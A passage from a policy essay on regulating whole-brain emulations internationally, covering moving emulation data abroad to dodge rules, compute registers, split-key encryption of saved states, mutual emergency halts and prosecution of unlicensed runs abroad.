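A sponsor could scan a brain in a country with strict rules and run the emulation in a country with none. At least one medical team has already divided a controversial procedure between countries. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor announced the birth of a boy conceived with DNA from three people. His team had created the embryo in the United States, where the FDA couldn't lawfully consider an application for the procedure, and transferred it to the mother's womb in Mexico.

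An emulation's data would be easier to move than an embryo. If a saved state held four bytes for each of 100 trillion synapses, it would take up 400 terabytes. A connection carrying 100 gigabits a second could send that in about nine hours, and one a hundred times faster could send it in just over five minutes. The emulation could be running on another continent before a court issued an order.

The computers needed to run a human brain model are harder to hide than its data. The Fudan run used so many graphics processors that few data centres could host a similar one without their owners noticing. Cooperating countries could require those owners to check a shared public register of approvals before hosting a human brain model. The register would also expose forgeries, such as the ethics approval that Chinese investigators said He Jiankui forged for his work on gene-edited babies, announced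 in 2018.

Encrypting every saved state would also help. The authority and the emulation's trust could each hold part of the key, so that a copy sent abroad would be useless unless both agreed to unlock it. An emulation would be less protected while running, because the computer has to decrypt it, so inspectors would need to check the hardware before it started.

Participating countries should recognise each other's emergency halts immediately and settle any disputes afterwards, since a mistaken pause does little harm. They should also prosecute their own citizens and companies for unlicensed runs abroad, as many countries already do for bribing foreign officials. These measures would not stop a government from running emulations in secret, but the authority could still keep Ms A's scan from that government by refusing to license any export to a country outside the agreement.
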